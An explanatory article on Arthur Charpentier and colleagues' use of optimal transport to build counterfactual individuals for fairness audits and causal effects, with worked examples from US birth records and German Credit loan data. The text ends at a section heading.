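# Arthur Charpentier's work on optimal transport for counterfactuals and counterfactual fairness

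## What does it mean to ask how a prediction would change for a person of another race or sex?

Arthur Charpentier, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), works with three colleagues on a way to estimate what a person's features, and a model's prediction about that person, would have been had a protected attribute been different. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use predictive models to estimate who will default, have an accident, need surgery or reoffend, and the data behind these models often reflect past discrimination. One way to check whether a model disadvantages a particular person is to ask what it would have predicted had that person been of another race or sex. The answer depends on what else about the person would have been different. Charpentier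 and his colleagues estimate those differences with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. They map the distribution of features in the person's own group onto the distribution in the other group, which gives an estimate of the features the person would have had in that group.

The colleagues are Emmanuel Flachaire and Ewen Gallic, of the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, and Agathe Fernandes Machado, who did her doctoral research at UQAM under Charpentier and Gallic. Charpentier is also an actuary. In *Fairness of predictive models*, the SCOR Foundation for Science describes a project led by Charpentier to reduce bias in pricing individual insurance policies.

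Three papers contain most of the work. Charpentier, Flachaire and Gallic (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Counterfactual Estimation*, defined the comparison for one individual, first with a single feature and then with several, and tried it on birth records from the United States. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, added a diagram of which features influence which and moved the features one at a time in that order, which they called sequential transport. The methods in both papers suit numbers better than categories such as occupation or neighbourhood, which have no obvious distance between them. Fernandes Machado, Gallic and Charpentier (2025) addressed this in a conference paper, *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, by replacing each category with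 a list of shares that sum to one. Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, later used sequential transport to split a difference between two groups into the parts that pass through separate features.

### Why a group average does not answer the individual

Most checks for discrimination compare groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires a model's predictions Ŷ to have the same distribution in both groups, P(Ŷ | S = 0) = P(Ŷ | S = 1), where S is the protected attribute. An auditor can check this from a list of predictions, but a woman who was refused a loan learns little from the result about her own case. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. The rates would match even if the model had rejected ten women it would have approved as men and approved ten it would have rejected as men.

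Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) call these two sets of women flipsets in *FlipTest*, a method for auditing classifiers. The model satisfies demographic parity when the two sets are the same size, however large they are. In an artificial hiring dataset that Black and colleagues examined, the women whom the model favoured over their male counterparts tended to have much longer hair than the women it disfavoured. A short-haired applicant might therefore have a complaint that comparing men with women would not reveal.

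In causal research, the average treatment effect has the same limitation. It is the mean difference that a change makes to an outcome across a whole population. If the change adds twenty points to half the population's scores and takes twenty from the other half's, the average is zero. Charpentier and colleagues call the average treatment effect "often uninformative" for someone who wants to know about one person with particular characteristics.

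Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion for the individual instead. A predictor is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols, for a person with features x in group s, and for every possible prediction y and every other group s′:

P(Ŷ[S←s](U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ[S←s′](U) = y | X = x, S = s)

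The conditions after the vertical bar are the same on both sides because both sides concern the same actual person. The arrow shows which value the attribute is given before the prediction is computed. U stands for background factors that no dataset records and the attribute does not affect. To compute the right-hand side, Kusner and colleagues infer what they can about U from the person's actual record, set the attribute to s′, and then recompute the features and the prediction with the same U. The last step needs an equation for every feature that depends on the attribute. Auditors seldom have these equations, and much of the later literature, including Charpentier's papers, is an attempt to do without them.

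### Changing one entry, or changing what follows from it

A much simpler test is to change the entry for sex in someone's record, leave the rest alone and run the model again. The test is most clearly inadequate when the model does not take the protected attribute as an input. The prediction then cannot change, so the model passes however it uses the other features.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the danger with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets premiums by the colour of the car will overcharge members of that race, even if it never records race. Leaving race out creates the unfairness. In a linear version of the example, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because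 including race lets the model separate aggressive drivers from people who only share their taste in cars.

Changing a single entry in a person's record can also produce a combination of traits that few real people have. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) give the example of a typical man whose record, with only the sex changed, describes a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. A model's training data contain few such women, so its prediction for this one is a poor guide to its predictions for women in general.

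Height is also the example that Fernandes Machado and colleagues use in their paper on categories. Take a woman who is 5 feet 4 inches tall. Her male counterpart, they write, would not be a man of 5 feet 4 but one of, say, 5 feet 10. Two Latin phrases name the two ways of comparing her with a man. A *ceteris paribus* comparison ("other things being equal") changes the protected attribute and holds every other feature fixed. A *mutatis mutandis* comparison ("with the necessary changes made") changes the attribute and also the features that it influences. If m(s, x) is the model's prediction, with s = 0 for women and s = 1 for men, the comparisons are

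- ceteris paribus: m(1, x) − m(0, x)
- mutatis mutandis: m(1, x*) − m(0, x)

where x* is the adjusted set of features. The pair (1, x*) is the counterfactual individual, the version of the woman that the method constructs in the other group.

Researchers are not always careful about which comparison counterfactual fairness involves. Fernandes Machado and colleagues, in their paper on sequential transport, paraphrase Kusner's question with the words "other things being equal", which suggests that all the features are held constant. Kusner's definition, however, holds constant only what does not causally depend on the attribute. Fernandes Machado (2026) describes it the same way in a seminar abstract, *Assessing Counterfactual Fairness via (Marginally) Optimal Transport*, and treats the criterion as a mutatis mutandis comparison.

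To make a mutatis mutandis comparison one has to know which features depend on the attribute. Researchers write such knowledge down as a causal graph, a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The smallest useful graph has three nodes:

sex → height → outcome, with a further arrow sex → outcome

Sex, the protected attribute, affects the outcome both directly and through height, which makes height a mediator. A ceteris paribus comparison includes only the direct effect, while a mutatis mutandis comparison includes both. If month of birth were added to the graph, it would have an arrow to the outcome but none from sex, so the woman's counterfactual version would keep her month of birth.

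In these graphs, the protected attribute has no causes. Fernandes Machado and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that, for an attribute such as race, this is a drawing convention. The convention does not establish that race is unrelated to everything outside the graph, and they do not interpret their results as causal effects of race without further assumptions.

### Optimal transport and the quantile map

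The graph shows that height should be adjusted, and optimal transport determines by how much. De Lara and colleagues compare the problem to turning one pile of sand into another, where a transport plan specifies where each grain must go. Let μ₀ be the distribution of features among women and μ₁ the distribution among men. A map T pushes μ₀ onto μ₁ if women's features have the distribution μ₁ after T moves them. Formally, μ₁(B) = μ₀(T⁻¹(B)) for every set B of feature values.

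Many maps do this. One that sent the shortest woman to the tallest man, the next shortest to the next tallest and so on would also reproduce the men's distribution. To choose among them one sets a cost c(x, T(x)) for each move, usually the squared distance, and takes the map with the lowest total:

minimise ∫ c(x, T(x)) dμ₀(x) over all maps T that push μ₀ onto μ₁

The solution is the optimal transport map, chosen because it changes people as little as possible while still giving them features that are normal in the other group. When no exact map exists, for instance between samples of different sizes, one person's weight can be split among several people in the other group.

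For a single numerical feature the solution has a simple form,

T(x) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x)).

F₀(x) is the share of group 0 with a value of x or less. F₁⁻¹ works in the opposite direction: given a share, it returns the value in group 1 at which that share is reached. So the map reads off a woman's rank among women and returns the height of the man with the same rank among men, which is why it goes by the name of quantile map. Five invented heights in each group, in inches, are enough to try it:

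| Share of the group at or below this height | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 68 | 74 |

For the woman who is 64 inches tall (5 feet 4), F₀(64) = 0.6. Among the men, the same share corresponds to a height of 70 inches (5 feet 10), so T(64) = 70. If the comparison had kept her height at 64 inches, her counterpart would have been shorter than every man in the sample.

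There are 120 ways to pair these five women with these five men. Pairing by rank moves the women 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6 inches, and the squares of those distances total 147. Pairing in reverse order gives 277. Swapping two partners in the pairing by rank, so that the woman of 66 inches is matched with the man of 66 inches and the shortest woman with the man of 71 inches, raises the total from 147 to 197. With plain distances instead of squares, this pairing and the pairing by rank would both total 27 inches. The theorem behind the quantile map therefore requires a strictly convex cost, one that grows faster and faster with distance, as a square does.

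Keeping a person's rank also connects transport with the definition of Kusner and colleagues. Suppose that height depends on sex and one background factor U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that within each sex a higher U always means a taller person. U is then the person's rank within their sex. The three-step calculation holds U fixed while changing sex, so it leads to the person of equal rank in the other group, as the quantile map does. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, explicitly assume that rank carries over, so a woman who outranks 60% of women would, as a man, have outranked 60% of men. They concede that no data can confirm this assumption, and whether transport yields true counterfactuals remains in dispute.

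A model might score job applicants by height alone, giving 50 points at 64 inches and five more for each additional inch. For the woman of 64 inches, the ceteris paribus difference is zero because the model does not use sex. Her counterfactual version scores 80, so the mutatis mutandis difference is 30 points. Strictly applied, counterfactual fairness counts this as a failure. Some researchers would make an exception for a "resolving variable", a feature that the protected attribute influences in a way they consider non-discriminatory. Plečko and Meinshausen leave such features unadjusted. They give the similar example of physical strength, which might be a legitimate consideration in hiring for a physical job, but perhaps not in choosing students for an athletics programme. If height were treated as a resolving variable, the 30-point difference would disappear. Whether to treat it that way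 is a judgement about the job that cannot be settled from data on heights.

### Two earlier routes to the counterfactual individual

Other researchers built counterfactual individuals by transport before Charpentier and colleagues did. In FlipTest, Black and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the optimal transport map from women to men, so that an auditor needs no causal model. De Lara and colleagues supplied a general theory and proved that optimal transport produces the same counterfactual individuals as the causal equations under some assumptions, which common linear models meet. Plečko and Meinshausen worked from a causal graph instead. Their method, released as the software package Fairadapt, adjusts each feature in turn so that a person keeps the same rank among people with the same values of that feature's causes.

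The 2023 paper by Charpentier, Flachaire and Gallic takes the transport approach. Several features together do not give people a single ranking, so the transport map can no longer be read simply as matching people of equal rank. Fernandes Machado and colleagues describe this map as usually complicated to estimate and hard to interpret. Sequential transport combines the transport and causal approaches by using the causal graph to set the order in which features are changed, then changing each one with a quantile map.

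## How does optimal transport estimate an effect for one individual, and what did it show about births?

Charpentier and colleagues take their vocabulary from medical research, using "treatment" for the variable whose effect they want to estimate. They apply the word to race, sex and smoking alike, although nobody can assign a person's race. A person with the treatment has s = 1, and a person without it has s = 0. Everyone has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it.

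In their main example, the treatment is that a baby's mother is Black, and the outcome is a "non-natural" delivery, roughly one involving at least a caesarean section. For a baby whose mother is not Black, the birth record contains Y(0), the outcome without the treatment, but nobody can observe Y(1), the outcome with it. Gunsilius (2025), in *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data*, calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

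Since individual effects are out of sight, researchers estimate averages. In this notation the average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same average among people with features x:

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) | x] − E[Y(0) | x]

The two can differ greatly. Gunsilius gives the example of New Jersey's minimum wage, which rose in 1992. One team found that the increase raised employment in fast-food restaurants, and another found that it reduced employment. A later analysis that accounted for restaurant size found a positive effect at smaller restaurants and a negative effect at larger ones.

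The CATE has the same x on both sides, so it is a ceteris paribus comparison. Charpentier and colleagues replace it with a mutatis mutandis version,

E[Y(1) | T(x)] − E[Y(0) | x],

where T is the optimal transport map from the untreated group to the treated group. With one feature, T is the quantile map. To estimate the expression they fit two outcome models, m₀ on people without the treatment and m₁ on people with it, and compute m₁(T(x)) − m₀(x). These models estimate what happens to people in each group. They are not lending or hiring models under audit, so the births study measures differences in deliveries and does not test an algorithm for fairness.

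Researchers more commonly adjust for differences between groups with the propensity score, the probability p(x) that a person with features x has the treatment. They estimate p(x), often by logistic regression, then weight each treated person by 1/p(x) and each untreated person by 1/(1 − p(x)). A treated patient with p(x) = 0.2 counts five times, to make up for similar patients who went untreated.

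This weighting suits a question such as whether patients heal faster at home or in hospital after surgery, where a patient's condition may have affected where they recovered. A baby's weight cannot affect its mother's race, but race may affect the delivery partly through the baby's weight. Weighting the records until Black and non-Black mothers had the same distribution of birth weights would remove that part of the difference.

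### A worked example

Charpentier and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated data. Half the people have the treatment. A feature X₁ follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the untreated, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1.2 among the treated. A second feature X₂ averages 0 in both groups and has a correlation of r = 0.4 with X₁. The outcome is

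Y = 2 + s + X₁ − X₂ + other terms,

where the other terms average zero and have nothing to do with the treatment. The treatment therefore adds 1 to the outcome directly and also raises X₁.

Suppose an analyst sees only X₁. The expected outcomes at X₁ = x are

- untreated: m₀(x) = 2 + 0.6x
- treated: m₁(x) = 3.53 + 0.73x

The slopes are below 1 because people with a high X₁ tend to have a high X₂, which lowers Y. The transport map keeps each person the same number of standard deviations from the mean, so T(x) = 2 + 1.2x. Substituting gives the two comparisons:

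- ceteris paribus: m₁(x) − m₀(x) = 1.53 + 0.13x
- mutatis mutandis: m₁(2 + 1.2x) − m₀(x) = 3 + 0.28x

An untreated person with x = 1 has an expected outcome of 2.6. With the treatment and the same x, it would be 4.27, a difference of 1.67. But this person's counterfactual feature is 3.2, which raises the expected outcome under treatment to 5.88 and the difference to 3.28. The extra 1.61 is the effect that runs through the feature, calculated by multiplying the feature's rise of 2.2 by the treated group's slope of 0.73. For any x, this effect is 0.73 × (2 + 0.2x), or about 1.47 + 0.15x. Fernandes Machado and colleagues later measured it with the untreated group's model, which here would give 1.2 + 0.12x and a larger direct effect.

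Among the untreated, x averages zero, so the average mutatis mutandis effect is 3, of which 1 comes directly from the treatment and 2 from the rise in X₁. A general formula in the body of the 2023 paper gives the average effect as the direct coefficient alone, which would be 1 here. The paper's appendix gives 3, which is correct for these equations because the treatment also changes X₁.

The ceteris paribus average, 1.53, is not the direct effect either, because it holds X₁ fixed but lets X₂ differ. Someone with X₁ = 0 is typical among the untreated but low among the treated. Treated people with a low X₁ also tend to have a low X₂, and a low X₂ raises the outcome.

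The average of 3 equals the difference between the groups' mean outcomes, which are 5 and 2. In general, transport can give individuals different effects, but these average to the difference between the groups' means as long as the models fit well. This is because T gives the untreated group the treated group's distribution of features, so the average of m₁(T(x)) over the untreated is the treated group's mean outcome.

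### Finding each person's counterpart

In real data the map is unknown, but one could instead look for a similar person in the other group. Classical nearest-neighbour matching does this by taking the untreated people one at a time and pairing each with the closest treated person not yet matched.

The result depends on which baby is matched first. For example, two babies of non-Black mothers might weigh 3,000 g and 3,400 g, and two babies of Black mothers 2,700 g and 3,100 g. If the 3,000 g baby is matched first, it gets the 3,100 g partner, leaving the 3,400 g baby with a partner 700 g lighter. If the 3,400 g baby is matched first, it gets the 3,100 g partner, and both babies have partners 300 g lighter.

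Optimal matching considers every pairing at once. Let Cᵢⱼ be the cost of pairing untreated person i with treated person j, and let Pᵢⱼ be 1 if they form a pair and 0 if not. The task is to

minimise Σ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ over all ways of giving each person exactly one partner.

With one feature and squared distances, this is again matching by rank. Every pairing uses each baby once, so the choice of pairing affects the estimates for individuals but not the average difference in outcomes.

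When the groups differ in size, P can contain fractions, and Charpentier and colleagues call the result a coupling. Each of the n₀ untreated people has a weight of 1 to distribute, and each of the n₁ treated people receives n₀/n₁. If a third baby, of 3,200 g, joined the two babies of non-Black mothers, each baby of a Black mother would receive a weight of 1.5. The 3,200 g baby would split its weight of 1 equally between those two babies, and its counterfactual birth weight would be the average of theirs, 2,900 g.

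A computer can solve this by linear programming, but C needs an entry for every possible pair. In the births data, that means about 3,000 billion entries for comparing boys with girls and about 1,200 billion for the comparison by race. With a single feature, sorting the records gives the quantile map without the matrix. With several features, one can work on samples. When Charpentier and colleagues varied the sample size from 1,000 to 150,000 births, the average estimate was fairly stable, but small samples gave wide confidence intervals.

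They could also use a formula, if they assumed that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution in each group. The transport map is then

T(x) = μ₁ + A(x − μ₀), with A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' mean features, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are their covariance matrices, which describe how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. The matrix A satisfies AΣ₀A = Σ₁, so the moved features have the same spread and correlations as the treated group's. With one feature, A is σ₁/σ₀, the ratio of the standard deviations, which was 1.2 in the worked example. With several features, the squared distance adds up changes in different units, so someone has to decide how a gram of birth weight compares with a pound of weight gain, which isn't necessary for the one-feature quantile map.

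### The births of 2013

Charpentier and colleagues applied these methods to records of births in the United States in 2013, 2,980,387 to non-Black mothers and 400,911 to Black mothers. About 34% of the deliveries were non-natural. Official figures in *Births in the United States, 2013* (Martin, Hamilton and Osterman, 2014) put the caesarean rate at a similar 32.7% overall, with 35.8% for non-Hispanic Black women and 32.0% for non-Hispanic white women.

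The first feature was the baby's weight. The researchers fitted a logistic model with a smooth curve for each group, which allowed the chance of a non-natural delivery to fall and then rise as weight increased. The last two columns below give the estimated difference in that chance, in percentage points, if a non-Black mother had been Black.

| Baby's weight (g) | Counterfactual weight (g) | Ceteris paribus | Mutatis mutandis |
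|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,595 | 0.58 | 7.94 |
| 2,500 | 2,301 | 1.99 | 5.53 |
| 3,000 | 2,863 | 3.24 | 4.53 |
| 3,500 | 3,375 | 4.86 | 4.42 |
| 4,000 | 3,890 | 7.78 | 5.16 |
| 4,500 | 4,415 | 11.70 | 7.46 |

A baby of 2,500 g is heavier than about 7% of babies of non-Black mothers. The baby at the same rank among those of Black mothers weighs 2,301 g. The estimated difference in the probability of a non-natural delivery is 1.99 points if the weight is held at 2,500 g, and 5.53 points if it is adjusted to 2,301 g. Both estimates use the same model for Black mothers, so the extra 3.54 points come entirely from the 199 g reduction in weight. Among small babies, the lower the weight, the more likely a non-natural delivery. At 4,500 g, the adjustment reduces the difference from 11.70 to 7.46 points, because a slightly lighter baby is easier to deliver.

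The estimates are least certain at the extremes, where there are few births and the large effects depend heavily on how one estimates the map. For the 2,500 g baby, the normal formula gives a counterfactual weight of 2,297 g and a difference of 5.60 points, almost the same as the quantile map. At 2,000 g, the formula gives 1,758 g instead of the quantile map's 1,595 g, and the difference is 5.15 points instead of 7.94. At 4,500 g, the difference is 9.41 points instead of 7.46.

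The other feature, the mother's weight gain during pregnancy, varies more among Black mothers. Transport therefore lowers low gains and raises high ones. A gain of 5 lb becomes 1 lb, 35 lb stays the same, and 55 lb becomes 58 lb. The estimated difference by race is about 4 to 5 points at all three values.

When the researchers transported the mother's weight gain and the baby's weight together, using the formula for normal distributions, a non-Black mother who gained 10.8 lb and had a baby of 2,584 g was matched to a Black mother who gained 7.6 lb and had a baby of about 2,392 g. With this method, every mother's estimated chance of a non-natural delivery would have been higher if she had been Black. Keeping both weights fixed would have suggested a lower chance for mothers of babies under about 2,500 g.

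The estimated effect of smoking changes sign even when the baby's weight is the only feature. Compared with a non-smoker whose baby weighs 2,500 g, a smoker whose baby weighs the same is 2.55 percentage points less likely to have a non-natural delivery, as if smoking protected her. Optimal transport instead uses the baby of equal rank among smokers' babies, which weighs 2,280 g. At that weight, the smoker is 1.15 percentage points more likely to have a non-natural delivery.

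Epidemiologists have long argued over a similar puzzle, the birth-weight paradox. Among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke usually have lower death rates than those whose mothers do not. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary, quotes VanderWeele's explanation. A smoker's baby may be small because of the smoking, while a non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous, so comparing the two at the same weight is biased against the non-smokers.

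Matching by rank can avoid this unfair comparison if smoking makes every baby lighter without changing their order by weight, and smokers are otherwise like non-smokers. Babies of equal rank would then have the same mix of other problems in both groups. But if smoking made some babies much lighter and did not affect others, the order would change and the comparison could become unfair again.

### When the differences are causal

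The height example assumed that a single background factor sets a person's rank within each group. Interpreting the births result causally requires the same assumption about the baby's weight, and Gunsilius adds that the treatment must be independent of that factor. The treatment must also share no unmeasured causes with the delivery. If poorer women were more likely both to smoke and to have complicated deliveries, part of the 1.15 points would be due to poverty. To separate the direct effect from the part that runs through weight, Fernandes Machado and colleagues add that no unmeasured factor may influence both the mediators and the outcome. A birth defect could easily influence both.

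The list of mediators must also be right. Suppose the data included the mother's age, and smokers were younger on average. Transporting age along with weight would then turn a 35-year-old non-smoker into a younger smoker, even though smoking does not change anyone's age.

Two features give little support for such conditions. Martin and colleagues note that the national birth files also cover prenatal care, pregnancy risk factors and who paid for the delivery, but the analysis uses none of these. The figures for race are best read as comparing babies of equal rank in two groups of mothers who differ in many other ways. The smoking figures have the same weakness.

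The comparison by the baby's sex is more credible, because sex at conception is close to random and depends little on the mother's circumstances. A boy weighing 4,500 g is matched to a girl weighing 4,338 g, who has the same rank by weight among girls as he has among boys. Her estimated chance of a non-natural delivery is 5.14 percentage points lower than his, whereas that of a girl who also weighs 4,500 g is 2.38 points higher.

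## How are several features, including categories, moved along a causal graph?

Charpentier and colleagues used a single map to move a mother's weight gain and her baby's weight together, without accounting for which influences the other. The mother's weight gain probably affects the baby's weight, and the reverse is much less plausible. In sequential transport, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic use such causal knowledge to decide which feature moves first.

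### One feature at a time

Their starting point is the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, a construction from the 1950s. Suppose that a non-smoker gained 30 lb, which puts her in the middle of the ranking of non-smokers. Her baby is heavier than 40% of the babies whose non-smoking mothers gained about 30 lb. If the middle of the ranking among smokers is 28 lb, her counterpart gained 28 lb. The counterpart's baby has the weight that exceeds 40% of the babies whose smoking mothers gained about 28 lb. In symbols,

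- x₁* = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x₁))
- x₂* = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x₂ | x₁) | x₁*)

F₀(x₂ | x₁) is the person's conditional rank, meaning their rank on x₂ among members of group 0 with the same x₁. Moving a third feature would require its rank among those with the same x₁ and x₂, and so on. If everyone in group 0 moves this way, their new features have the same joint distribution as those in group 1. The distribution of weight gain matches, and so does the distribution of birth weight at each level of weight gain.

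With a causal graph, there is less to condition on. A feature's parents are the variables with an arrow pointing into it, and sequential transport ranks a person only among people with similar parents. If weight gain affects birth weight, and birth weight alone affects the length of the hospital stay, the stay is ranked among babies of similar weight, whatever their mothers gained. This works because a causal graph splits the joint distribution into a product, as Fernandes Machado and colleagues set out in their 2026 paper:

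P(x₁, …, x_d | s) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁, s) × … × P(x_d | parents of x_d, s)

Moving each factor from group 0 to group 1 moves the whole product. If the graph omits a real causal link, the product is wrong, and the moved group may not resemble group 1.

*Gaussian Simulations*, a chapter of the e-book of code that accompanies the sequential transport paper, goes through the algorithm for one person in group 0:

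1. Order the features so that every parent comes before the features it influences.
2. Take the first feature in the order. Weight the members of group 0 by how close their parent features are to the person's, and estimate the person's conditional rank from the weighted sample.
3. Weight the members of group 1 by how close their parent features are to the person's parent features as already moved.
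4. Read off the value at the same rank in the weighted sample from group 1.
5. Go on to the next feature, until all have moved.

A feature whose only parent is the protected attribute needs no weights, and its step is the ordinary quantile map.

### A simulated person

The paper's numerical example uses two normally distributed features. In group 0, each has mean −1 and standard deviation 1.2, and their correlation is 0.5. In group 1, each has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.9, and their correlation is −0.4. The example moves a person from group 0 with x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −1.

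Suppose that x₁ causes x₂. The person's x₁ of −2 is 0.83 standard deviations below the mean of group 0, so it moves to 0.75, which is the same position in group 1. The person's x₂ of −1 is then compared with the x₂ of group 0 members who also have x₁ = −2. Their x₂ averages −1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.04, so the person is 0.48 standard deviations above their average, although −1 is exactly average for group 0 as a whole. Members of group 1 with x₁ = 0.75 have an average x₂ of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The moved x₂ is 0.48 standard deviations above that average, or about 2.2.

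The model under examination gives each person a probability,

m(x₁, x₂, s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(x₁ + x₂)/2 − s])).

The published formula adds 1 for members of group 1 instead of subtracting it. The code in *Fast Transport on a Grid with Numerical Covariates*, another chapter of the e-book, subtracts, and only subtraction gives the published results. Fernandes Machado and colleagues estimated the distributions from simulated samples and obtained these scores:

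| Change | Effect (points) | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.24% |
| Group changed from 0 to 1 | −10.66 | 7.59% |
| x₁ moved | +15.63 | 23.22% |
| x₂ moved, given x₁ | +38.18 | 61.40% |

The fall of 10.66 points is the ceteris paribus difference, which makes the model appear to favour group 0, but the mutatis mutandis difference is a rise of about 43 points. The table also shows where the rise comes from, which a single multivariate map would not show.

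If x₂ causes x₁ instead, x₂ moves first and the final score is 56.34%. Both maps reproduce the distribution of group 1, so we cannot tell from data on the two features which order is right. Using the exact normal distributions instead of estimates, the two orders would give scores of 61.6% and 52.6%, so the choice of graph matters more here than it appears to from the published figures. Multivariate optimal transport, which uses no graph, gives 56.5%. It moves people an average squared distance of 13.1, compared with 13.6 for sequential transport in either order.

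Running the code in the grid chapter gives 40.9%, where the paper has 61.40%. The line of that code that moves x₂ swaps the person's two features.

### New people, and features with many parents

Matching pairs the people in a dataset, so an auditor has to solve the problem again to find a match for a new applicant. Sequential transport estimates distributions, so the auditor can look up the new applicant's rank in them without recalculating anything.

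In the e-book, computing one curve of moved values at 101 points takes about three minutes. A faster version divides the range of each feature into cells and stores the ranks and quantiles for every cell. With a coarse grid of ten cells per feature and 100 people per group, this version moves a simulated person from (0.87, 0.01) to (2.94, 1.03), close to the (2.90, 1.00) obtained from the exact distributions.

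The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of features, but each step becomes harder as a feature gains parents. With 500 cells per feature, the stored table has 500 entries for a feature without parents, 250,000 for a feature with one parent and 125 million for a feature with two. Each added parent also leaves fewer comparable people in the data. In the simulated example, about 31 of every 100 members of group 1 have an x₁ within 0.5 of the moved value, 0.75. If a second, unrelated parent reduced the number by the same proportion, about ten people would remain, and a third would leave about three, too few for a useful rank. The 2026 paper proves that the estimated maps approach the true ones as the samples grow, but one of its conditions is that the groups' data cover the values involved.

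### When the same rank gives the causal counterfactual

In the height example, keeping a woman's rank gave the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues define, because a single background factor set her rank. The argument extends to several features if each has an equation of the form

xⱼ = hⱼ(s, parents of xⱼ, uⱼ),

where the single noise term uⱼ stands for everything else that affects the feature. It is independent of the protected attribute and of the other features' noise, and a higher uⱼ always means a higher xⱼ. One can also rescale uⱼ so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which only relabels the noise.

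Among members of group 0 with the same parents, the people with a lower xⱼ are then exactly the people with a lower uⱼ. It follows that

F₀(xⱼ | parents) = P(Uⱼ ≤ uⱼ) = uⱼ,

so the conditional rank is the noise. The same reasoning in group 1 gives

F₁⁻¹(uⱼ | moved parents) = hⱼ(1, moved parents, uⱼ).

The left side is the value sequential transport assigns, and the right side is the value the equation gives when the attribute changes and the noise stays the same. Since the same rule has already moved the parents, the argument applies to each feature in turn, from the first in the graph to the last.

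The counterfactuals depend heavily on the assumption that a higher uⱼ raises the feature in both groups. If whatever raises a feature in group 0 lowered it in group 1, the two distributions could stay the same, yet the person at the top of group 0 would belong at the bottom of group 1. In the 2026 paper, Fernandes Machado and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals are compatible with the same data, and describe sequential transport as a way of selecting one that people can interpret.

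### Turning a category into shares

None of this works for a feature such as occupation, whose categories have no natural order. The sequential transport paper instead uses a model, fitted in the other group, to predict the category from its parents, then draws a category at random with the predicted probabilities. If the model gives a woman's male counterpart a 62% chance of being married and a 27% chance of never having married, he may be married in one run and never married in the next, so her predicted income could change between runs even though her own data stay the same.

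In their paper on categories, Fernandes Machado and colleagues replace the category with a composition, a list of shares that sum to one. They train a classifier to predict the category from the person's other features and keep its probabilities. With three categories and multinomial logistic regression, the usual choice, the shares are

(1, e^a, e^b) / (1 + e^a + e^b),

where a and b are weighted sums of the other features. These shares vary continuously, so optimal transport can move them, and nobody has to put the categories in order.

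The price is that the composition may not agree with the category that it replaces. The authors use the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records, and merge its ten loan purposes into cars, equipment and other. One borrower took out a loan for a car. Three of the classifiers that they tried give that borrower these shares:

| Classifier | Car | Equipment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial regression on three numerical features | 40.86% | 42.38% | 16.76% |
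| The same with seven categorical features added | 46.80% | 24.06% | 29.14% |
| Gradient boosting | 61.14% | 13.10% | 25.76% |

The usual way to convert shares back into a category is to pick the category with the largest share. With the smallest model, this turns the car loan into an equipment loan before any transport. The larger models get the category right but differ in how typical a car buyer they make the borrower appear.

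Even with a better classifier, two borrowers who differ only in the purpose of the loan would have the same composition and the same counterfactual, because the shares depend only on the other features. Discarding each borrower's actual purpose is a considerable loss for a method meant to answer questions about individuals.

### Moving the shares

Shares must stay positive and sum to one, so one of the paper's two procedures works with logarithms of their ratios. For three shares, these can be log(x₁/x₃) and log(x₂/x₃), which can take any value. The paper's illustrations divide by the geometric mean of all the shares instead. The procedure computes the log-ratios for both groups, treats them as normally distributed, and applies the transport formula used in the births study. It then takes exponentials and divides them by their sum to turn the result back into shares.

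A shift in a log-ratio multiplies the odds. Adding log 2 to log(x₁/x₃) for the car buyer in the top row of the table would double the odds of "car" against "other" and change the shares to 58.0%, 30.1% and 11.9%.

The other procedure matches people in the two samples directly, as in the births study, but with a cost designed for shares. For compositions x and y with d categories, the cost is

c(x, y) = log[(1/d) Σ yᵢ/xᵢ] − (1/d) Σ log(yᵢ/xᵢ).

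The transport cost is zero when the two compositions are identical, and it depends only on the ratios between their shares. For example, a move from (1%, 49.5%, 49.5%) to (2%, 49%, 49%) has the same squared distance as a move from (50%, 25%, 25%) to (51%, 24.5%, 24.5%), but its transport cost is more than 300 times as high because it doubles the first share.

For this cost function, a theorem guarantees a unique optimal map when the compositions in group 0 have a continuous distribution. There is no formula for the map, so the matching problem is solved numerically. The computing time grows with the number of possible pairs raised to the power 1.5, so doubling both groups multiplies it by about eight. The log-ratio procedure works easily with large samples but needs a lot of computation when there are very many categories.

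### Loans and marital status

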